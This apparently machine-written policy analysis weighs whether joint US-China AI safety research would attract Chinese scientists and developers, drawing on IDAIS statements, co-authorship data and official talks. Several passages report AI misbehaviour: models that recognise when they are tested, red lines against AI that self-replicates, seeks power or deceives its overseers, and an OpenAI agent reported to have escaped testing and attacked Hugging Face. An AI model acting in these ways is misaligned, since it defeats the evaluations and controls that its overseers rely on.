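# Joint AI safety research as a benefit to Chinese scientists and AI developers

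## What joint AI safety research means and who would take part

Joint AI safety research is work on the risks of artificial intelligence that researchers from two countries plan and carry out together. Western governments, universities and institutes that want China's help in reducing those risks could offer such work in return. The value of that offer depends on whether Chinese researchers and AI developers would see joint safety research as a benefit.

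The answer is hard to guess from outside. China is close enough to the United States in AI that Chinese laboratories already know, or could work out, much of what a Western partner might teach them. Many in China also suspect that Western concern about AI safety serves to hold their country back. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the official talks while at the research organisation GovAI, wrote before the September 2026 summit that trust was low on both sides. He cited a Chinese state-media op-ed that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

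*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue a common goal independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses, without undertaking any work together. Collaboration means pursuing the goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) did when they ran a joint testing exercise.

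Joint research is a form of collaboration in which researchers have to share methods and data, and sometimes the models themselves. Reading each other's papers does not count, and neither does signing the same declaration, as senior Chinese and Western scientists have done at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Coordination requires much less sharing. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to show the other any equipment. But even enemies can collaborate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear arms agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment.

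Three fields come up most often as candidates for joint research. *Alignment* is research on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It responds to concern about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Alignment work can also make a model more capable, which matters a great deal between rivals. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves both safety and performance, so a laboratory that shares such a technique also shares some capability.

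*Evaluation science* is the study of how to measure reliably what a model can do and how it tends to behave. A model may fail a test because the tester asked badly, even though a more skilful tester could get it to succeed. Testers therefore need *elicitation*, the skill of getting the best performance a model is capable of.

*Biosecurity safeguards* are measures that make it harder to use AI to create or spread dangerous biological agents. A developer might train a model to refuse certain questions about pathogens, or remove hazardous information from its training data. Testing such a safeguard requires knowing what a dangerous answer would look like. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities can leak sensitive national security information to a partner.

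### Why a near-peer is a different kind of partner

If a Western institute made this offer to a country with no advanced AI of its own, it would be close to aid. The country would get testing tools it could not build and training for its scientists, while the institute would give up and risk little.

China needs less from a research partner than an aid recipient would, and it has more to contribute. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judge that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, confirmed that China's most advanced AI had become globally competitive. China's AI talent predates that model. Microsoft opened a research institution in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly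 advanced the field. Several Chinese institutions also already run safety evaluations.

The partnership would build on existing collaboration. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety. Their complete data end in 2022, and most American safety papers have no foreign author at all. Still, some Chinese scientists have been doing joint research for years, so it would not be a new privilege for them if a Western institute offered it.

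Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology for several reasons, but only some of them apply to AI. Sometimes the country that is ahead can share technology with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because preventing accidental Soviet detonations made the United States safer too. Rivals have also worked together to share costs, as on the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project. The reason that best fits two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities is a risk that crosses borders and that neither can manage alone.

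That motive makes research harder to use as an inducement. If a safety technique lowers the risk for everyone, China benefits once the technique is public, whether or not Chinese scientists helped to find it, because Chinese researchers can read the published paper as easily as American ones. Joint research therefore has to offer them something they can't get from reading, perhaps unpublished know-how or a say in how others define and test for danger. The giver also has more to lose than with aid, since a state that thinks it is ahead may fear that working together will help its rival catch up.

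### The Chinese parties

"China" would not be the one accepting or declining. The people who might take part answer to different employers and want different things.

University scientists have the most ordinary reasons to take part. Bucknall and colleagues observe that academics often work with colleagues in a rival country simply because those colleagues know something useful. Chinese academics also have a political role. Singer and colleagues describe them as main channels for policy ideas, and some advise the Communist Party's top leaders. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main centre for these academics. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Academics in that position presumably value foreign partners partly because the partnerships add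 to their influence in China.

Commercial developers such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba have products to sell, and their government wants them to sell more. Within weeks of R1's release, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping, whose stated priorities were to spread AI rapidly and make China self-sufficient in producing it. Companies in hostile countries do cooperate, but usually to keep supply chains working or products compatible with a foreign market. A firm that would never spare an engineer to co-author a paper on alignment might well be interested in a testing standard that foreign customers accept. There are small signs of wider interest. In a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute and several academics discussed,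 among other things, cooperation between the two countries' technical communities on the safety of frontier (the most advanced) models. However, Fu directs an AI governance centre, which is fairly removed from the teams that train Alibaba's models.

State-backed laboratories could also take part, alongside universities and firms. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, have all done substantial work on safety evaluations. Some of these evaluations resemble Western ones, such as tests of whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. On paper, these laboratories are the most natural partners for evaluation science because they have the staff and are used to testing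 models without a product to defend. However, they are also the partners most likely to worry American security officials because of their closeness to the state.

A foreign institute would probably first approach the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It grew out of the concerns of a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Those concerns gained respectability in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. After Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, an internationally connected group in China created CnAISDA as a counterpart, launching it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

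CnAISDA is a network, not an agency. It links universities, government-backed research centres and research groups inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, each of which keeps its own identity. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and it showed few signs of testing models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Its leaders said they had government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but the exact relationship was unclear. They suspect that Beijing backs it mainly to take part in global discussions, and less because it worries about catastrophe. Under an agreement, CnAISDA could make introductions and lend political cover, but its members would have to do the research, and the three kinds of institution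 it links do not include commercial developers.

The ministries rank above them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has the most direct presence in CnAISDA. One of its organisations there, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a surprising inclusion because it has little connection to AI in particular. It coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has an arm that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for development as a counterweight to the safety specialists. Whatever its role, a Western university doing due diligence on CnAISDA will quickly come across it. The Ministry of Commerce matters because the dialogue on AI that opened in September 2026 began under the trade consultations between China and the United States.

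The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which causes confusion at every one of these levels. CnAISDA's Chinese name contains it, and translates more literally as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network". English speakers in this field usually use "safety" for preventing systems from going wrong and "security" for protecting against attack and theft. A Chinese official who endorses work on AI *anquan* may have in mind a model that escapes control, a cyberattack, or text that embarrasses the state. Evaluations by CnAISDA's members cover a similar range, from catastrophic risks to outputs that China considers harmful to its national image. Translators do not always choose consistently between the two English words. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" for Xi's appeal in Shenzhen in the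 headline and "security risks" in the line below it. Two teams could therefore agree to joint work on AI *anquan* and only later discover that they had different projects in mind.

### The official talks

Scientists can work together without their governments agreeing first, but official talks show what each government is willing to be seen discussing. The first US-China talks dedicated to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Decoder reported beforehand that the meeting was not aimed at technical or other cooperation, and that American officials planned to set out their view of AI risks and complain about Chinese uses of AI that threatened US security. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* later reported that the talks produced no joint statement or specific cooperation project, though their tone was fairly positive.

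The next attempt came two years later, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two sides agreed to start a new dialogue. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", a narrow goal that each country can pursue separately.

The first exchange followed in September, as part of the trade negotiations. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed four days later that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement gives responsibility for AI safety to officials who work mainly on tariffs and export controls,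 and makes it easy for a Chinese negotiator to weigh AI safety against those issues.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended the same week. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, listed two results, a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese side, however, went on calling the forum an AI dialogue.

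It is unclear from the public record whether the November round took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments still had not named a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules for AI. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for November and mentioned no session or result in his Caixin column on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

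The plans for the round are better documented, and joint research does not appear in them. The closest item was Bessent's statement to a New York audience on 10 November that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subject is evaluation science, but exchanging practices is coordination rather than joint research. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list the item. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), listed the Chinese priorities as a common way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider exchange that gives China and other countries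 a fuller voice.

Yet the Chinese list includes a research problem, although neither government has called it one. Officials cannot agree to report a "serious loss of control" until they agree on which model behaviour counts as one and how to detect it. The incident channel has the same gap, because the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would trigger a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Diplomats can decide who staffs the channel, but setting the criteria for a warning is work for people who test models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might begin with this work, through limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

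## The case that Chinese scientists would gain from it

The Chinese case for joint work on AI safety comes mainly from a small group of senior academics in Beijing. Andrew Yao has argued for it since 2023, as has Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan and Chinese Academy of Sciences professor Zeng Yi have endorsed it in joint statements with Western colleagues. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, has argued for it at length in print.

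Just before Trump's visit to Beijing, Xiao (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse can spread from one country to others, so neither government can manage them alone and neither gains if they go unmanaged. Xiao reported from personal observation that experts on both sides share these worries whatever their politics. In September, Xiao proposed a joint technical working group in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The group would meet regularly and exchange experience as the most advanced models change.

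Some Western partners make similar arguments. Three American policy specialists went to China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control and came back stressing the need for collaboration (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has proposed an international coalition of safety institutes, according to TMTPost. Its members would develop ways of training AI to behave benevolently, ideally keeping that work separate from efforts to make AI more intelligent.

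Much of what Chinese scientists need isn't in any paper yet. This gives them a reason, which shared danger alone does not, to work with foreigners instead of reading the published results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose steering committee includes Yao, Zhang and Xue, describes the auditing of AI models as a developing but immature field. Some models have begun to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. Testers in Beijing and London both face this problem, and no solution has been published.

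Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, goes further in a prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Li argues that as the two countries' AI systems converge, they become exposed to the same kinds of technical failure, so a shared understanding of those failures becomes more valuable to both countries. On this view, China's being a near-peer is a reason for joint research, because a country with much weaker models would have fewer failures worth comparing.

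### What the scientists asked for at five meetings

The best record of what this group wants comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Each of the five meetings has produced a signed statement, and the signatories' requests have changed a good deal from one statement to the next.

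The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Besides Yao and Zhang, the Chinese signatories were Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text of the statement. The signatories called AI safety a global public good, wanted advances in it "shared widely", and asked for a global network of institutions for safety research and governance. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The network implies some joint work, but developers could spend all of the safety money in their own countries.

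The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, and this time most signatories were Chinese. Xue Lan and Fu Ying joined, along with executives from two commercial developers, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. The scientists compared research agendas on the first day, according to IDAIS, but their statement centred on proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

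Joint research became prominent in Venice that September. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the recommendations made there, as did younger researchers from Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gardels reproduced them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists and companies would pay into the funds, which would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

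Part of that money would go to verification methods, which let an outsider check a claim about an AI system without learning the developer's secrets. A government might use one to check that a rival had honestly declared a large training run. The signatories thought it important to have "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification methods", so that everyone would trust the results. This is the best argument in the series for working together, because it applies even if both sides are equally skilled. If American engineers alone designed the device that checks Chinese data centres, China would have good reason to suspect a hidden flaw, and publishing the design might not remove that suspicion.

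The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people supervising them. Two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology signed its statement, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun. The signatories wanted governments to require safety evaluations from developers. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and "safe-by-design" systems that would not need safety added afterwards. Each country's own developers would do the evaluations. The international body would coordinate rather than do research, though its staff might need joint research to do their job.

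By the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the emphasis had moved to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. The signatories warned that within a year criminals and terrorists with few resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. In the full statement, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, they recommend for both cyberattacks and biology that the leading AI countries each build *domestic* capacity to evaluate models.

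The London proposals that involve more than one country call for coordination, such as governments sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks and aligning their rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories also wanted more research on safeguards, with developers publishing their tools, but they never asked researchers from two countries to work on a project together.

The statement's two official language versions differ on this point. In English, the signatories recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts". In the Chinese translation, they recommend that states commit to making those efforts *jointly* (共同努力). Where the English refers to "domestic" capacity, the Chinese uses *zizhu* (自主), which means independent or self-directed and is a standard word in Chinese policy on technological self-reliance. A Chinese reader could therefore find more emphasis on both cooperation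 and self-reliance in the statement than an English reader would.

In their most recent statement, the scientists asked for something other than joint research, but that doesn't mean they have lost interest in it. A group that expects serious attacks within a year has little reason to wait for an international fund, and a country without competent testers of its own can't contribute much to a joint test. Xiao still wants the two sides to move closer on evaluation methods. Even so, Western institutes shouldn't assume that joint research is what these scientists now want most.

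### What Chinese academics already do with foreigners

Chinese scientists also show that they value joint research by spending time on it. In a count by Bucknall and colleagues, they were the most common foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022. The count includes only papers with an American author, so it leaves out work that Chinese scientists did solely with colleagues from other countries, such as Britain or Singapore. A paper with authors from several foreign countries counts once for each country.

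Newer counts cover AI as a whole. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports, from Georgetown University data, that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 papers together over a decade. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, published in the magazine WIRED, found that 141 papers at the field's best-known conference, or 2.7 per cent, came from American and Chinese laboratories working together. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, or 3 per cent. Collaboration has continued despite worsening politics but has grown more slowly than the field. Knight counted the papers with an AI coding tool, so small differences are weak evidence. It is unknown how many of the 141 papers dealt with safety.

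Safety is probably a small part of the total. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, some 2 per cent of all AI research. Chinese organisations contributed to 12 per cent of them and American ones to 30 per cent. The analysis defines safety very broadly, and it may well undercount Chinese work because it omits articles published only in Chinese.

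Chinese and Western institutions have also worked together, mostly on policy. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to CISS. In August 2024 they published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) with the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group. These are joint projects, but CISS and Brookings could write a glossary without sharing models or test data, or agreeing on how to run an experiment.

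The Singapore Consensus is the largest joint product on technical research. The government of Singapore brought scientists together in April 2025 to agree on which safety problems most needed work. That meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which has 88 signatories from 11 countries. The second edition, from a meeting in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the fourteen members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions, including Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. One of the three lead writers is at Concordia AI.

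The contributors to the 2026 edition also include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. They endorsed the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers can share with minimal risk to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. They commented on successive drafts of a list of problems, but they did not divide the problems among themselves, and none of them has to work with foreign researchers on any of the problems.

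The *International AI Safety Report* is even larger, with more than 100 experts writing it under Bengio's leadership. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The report reviews existing science, so its contributors work together by reading and summarising other people's experiments. It nonetheless has readers in Beijing. Xiao proposed that the official dialogue organise its agenda around the report's three categories of risk, which are misuse, malfunction and effects on society as a whole.

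Chinese scientists have also set up their own network, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). It launched in 2025 under an alliance of scientific organisations for the Belt and Road region, the area covered by China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its chairs are Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Members plan to meet on selected frontier topics and produce joint research and reports. The network's opening statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), concerns the duties of researchers and does not propose any experiments.

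Of AIR Net's 30 expert members, 22 work in mainland China or Hong Kong. The rest come from places such as Munich, Moscow, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and none are from an American university. The network is good evidence that Chinese academics want international partners. But it also suggests that they can find them without American help, so an American university offering joint research would be competing with other foreign institutions.

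### What a Chinese scientist might gain

Better methods are the most obvious benefit. American authors contributed to 44 per cent of the most-cited safety articles in ETO's data and Chinese authors to 18 per cent, and Chinese organisations tend to be less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. A Chinese scientist who wants to learn elicitation would therefore have more potential teachers abroad. Tsinghua, however, was the fifth-largest producer of safety articles in the world and the only institution outside the United States in the top ten. The figures end in 2023, so they miss the recent growth of Chinese AI.

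Visiting researchers can learn details that a laboratory's papers leave out. The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that evaluation results may depend heavily on how the tester configures the system, including which tools and memory the model gets, and calls for testers to document these choices. Until testers do so consistently, the easiest way to learn how a good laboratory sets up its tests is to work in one. Chinese partners would have something to teach in return, since the same agenda lists safety testing in many languages as an unsolved problem, and testers in Beijing are well placed to find a model that behaves well in English but badly in Chinese.

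Model access might be worth more, but the evidence for it is thin. Researchers on both sides already use each other's open-weight models. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found Meta's Llama in 106 papers by Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen in 63 papers with at least one American author. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, told the magazine that the two countries' AI communities are enmeshed and "both benefit from the arrangement". But Chinese scientists don't need a partner to download open-weight models, and they can't download an American company's closed model or a version of it without safeguards. The London signatories wanted governments to give "relevant authorities" early access to some models, which wouldn't extend to a professor in another country.

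Joint research could also bring Chinese scientists money. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, wrote that funding for dedicated safety research in China remained weak and that Beijing had yet to make major investments through its national science foundation. If that is still true, a fund like the one proposed in Venice would attract Chinese university groups more than another conference would.

*Recognition* is a more ordinary academic motive. In ETO's data, safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles generally. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) found that joint papers had more impact across AI, though this may be partly because strong scientists attract foreign partners more easily. Younger researchers such as Pan Xudong, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, have more to gain from the attention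 than Yao, who already has a Turing Award. Pan signed the 2025 statement alongside Hinton and Bengio and contributed to the Singapore agenda the following year.

Joint work could also give Chinese scientists *influence over which risks the field studies*. Xiao complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks and has left the United States to shape much of the discussion. In Singapore, by contrast, Chinese scientists sit on the committee that oversees the list. One of the main priorities in the 2026 edition is the safety of open-weight models, which matters to China because its developers release so many of them. It is unclear whether the Chinese members pushed for this, since their Western colleagues had their own reasons to include it.

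The benefit with the best evidence is access to decision-makers in China. After the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists had similar meetings after Shanghai in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* cites research by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI regulation, that may explain how this works. Academics, journalists and company researchers in China follow international debates and use what they learn to help shape regulations. An academic with foreign partners would hear of new findings early and could present them to officials as the view of the world's leading scientists.

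Events that summer fit this account. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's review of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, and that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned about losing control of systems that improve themselves. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But it is hard to say how much of this came from foreign partnerships. Xi had announced a global AI governance initiative in October 2023, before most of these meetings, so Li may have been repeating established policy.

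### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, found an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems. Its engineers first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from leading providers. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad), on the company's own machines, so none of the attacker's data had to be sent outside the company (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

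The attacking agent reportedly came from OpenAI, which had been testing it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the two companies were investigating together. In Xiao's view, the fact that a Chinese model helped contain an American system that had escaped its test shows "the importance of international cooperation when unexpected AI failures occur".

The incident weakens the idea that China would only take from joint research, because a Western company urgently needed a capable model and a Chinese developer had published one that worked. But in Hugging Face's account, its engineers simply downloaded the model, and no Chinese scientist did anything during the incident. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", whereas a joint project would require a lot of permission. It also isn't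 obvious what Zhipu's researchers gained apart from good publicity. If anything, the incident is an argument for publishing open models.

It did expose a problem that researchers from the two countries could usefully study together, namely how a safeguard can let a defender examine an attack without helping the attacker. Chinese developers will face the same problem if they put stricter safeguards on the models they host themselves.

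### From signatures to demand

The advocates are distinguished and have been consistent, but it is much less clear how many Chinese scientists they speak for. CHAI and IDAIS have published lists of the signatories for the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Signatories | From China | From Chinese commercial developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | None |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | Zhipu, ByteDance |
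| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 | Zhipu |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | StepFun |

Many people signed more than one of the four statements. In total, 25 different people from China signed, and only four of them worked for companies that train large models. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed any of the four. Tang Jie of Zhipu is the most committed of the company scientists. He is also an initial signatory of a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its list of *Individual Signatories*. But he is also a professor at Tsinghua, so his views are a poor guide to what other developers think.

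The signatories were also at least partly self-selected, since people who think AI safety is a Western pretext are unlikely to spend three days in Venice discussing it. Signing takes little effort, and a scientist can sincerely endorse "international cooperation" without wanting to spend a year of laboratory time on it. Hosting a meeting, writing a paper with a foreigner or setting up a network takes more effort, so they are better evidence of demand. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, both helped host the 2025 meeting.

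The group's seniority is partly an advantage, because Yao and Zhou run institutes and can assign people to a joint project, which doctoral students could not do. Other researchers also share their interests. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes many Chinese AI researchers, especially younger ones, as regular readers of the international debate, though this does not mean they want foreign co-authors.

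There appears to be no published survey of whether Chinese AI researchers want joint work on safety. Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI has polled students and scholars in AI-related fields, but the results that Corvino and Li cite concern whether "strong AI" (human-level systems and beyond) is possible. Some 76 per cent thought it was.

Corvino and Li's own survey is more relevant to the question, but it covered students rather than scientists or AI developers. In April 2024 they polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Of these, 60.7 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and about 26 per cent agreed. The question covered any form of cooperation, including a treaty that involves no scientists. Only 17 per cent of the students thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they ranked misaligned AI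 last among the possible causes of human extinction. Corvino and Li also caution that support for cooperation matches the Chinese government's position, and that although the answers were anonymous, respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid.

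## The case that it is a weak inducement beside chips and delisting

The scientists who signed the IDAIS statements had travelled to talk about safety. Visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 met a wider group, including executives, engineers and people close to the regulators. One visitor's ranking of what this group wanted from the United States did not include joint research.

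### What Chinese contacts asked for in Shanghai

The ranking comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by four specialists for the Asia Society. Three of the four attended. They drew on panels, closed-door meetings, exhibition stands and private conversations, and left most of their contacts unnamed. Alvin Wang Graylin ranked the requests he heard "by frequency and intensity".

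The most frequent request was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations, and contacts described delisting as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. They did not ask for Huawei to be removed, which has accepted that its listing is permanent. The next most frequent request was for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Contacts thought this was more achievable than buying EUV machines, which print the finest circuits, and they expected China to have usable EUV machines of its own in about five years.

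The last two items are closer to offers than requests. Contacts were willing to invest alongside Americans, both in the United States and in AI infrastructure for developing countries. They also raised mutual restraint in commercial competition, with Beijing pressing Chinese firms to compete less fiercely abroad.

This is one visitor's ranking. Graylin doesn't say how many people made each request, or which requests came from officials and which from company executives. He attributes them to Beijing, though the first clearly suits particular companies. Recent events probably also moved delisting up the ranking. The Pentagon expanded its blacklist of Chinese firms in June (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?*). Six days before the conference opened, *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms* (Seth,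 2026) reported Beijing's protest at the blacklisting of more than 60 companies.

The absence of joint research from requests made to well-connected American visitors is also weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to ask these visitors for things that only Washington can grant, and a professor who wants an American co-author can write to one directly.

Still, Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, heard much the same when he met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he writes that they complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power remotely, then about listings of companies, and only then asked to move the conversation towards managing risk. The order differs from Graylin's, and Beall was arguing that American pressure works,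 so he had a reason to stress how much it hurts. But neither man reports anyone asking for joint research.

Chips were still the main source of friction in November. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a Chinese official condemned new American chip curbs covering five countries as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The meeting did not resolve the dispute, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

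### How much the chips are worth

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to want chips. Asia Society reported that Zhipu had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at a fifth of their previous number because demand overwhelmed its servers. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so the most advanced training still relies largely on foreign hardware reached through offshore partners. A joint paper on alignment would not give Zhipu the computing capacity to serve the customers it turned away.

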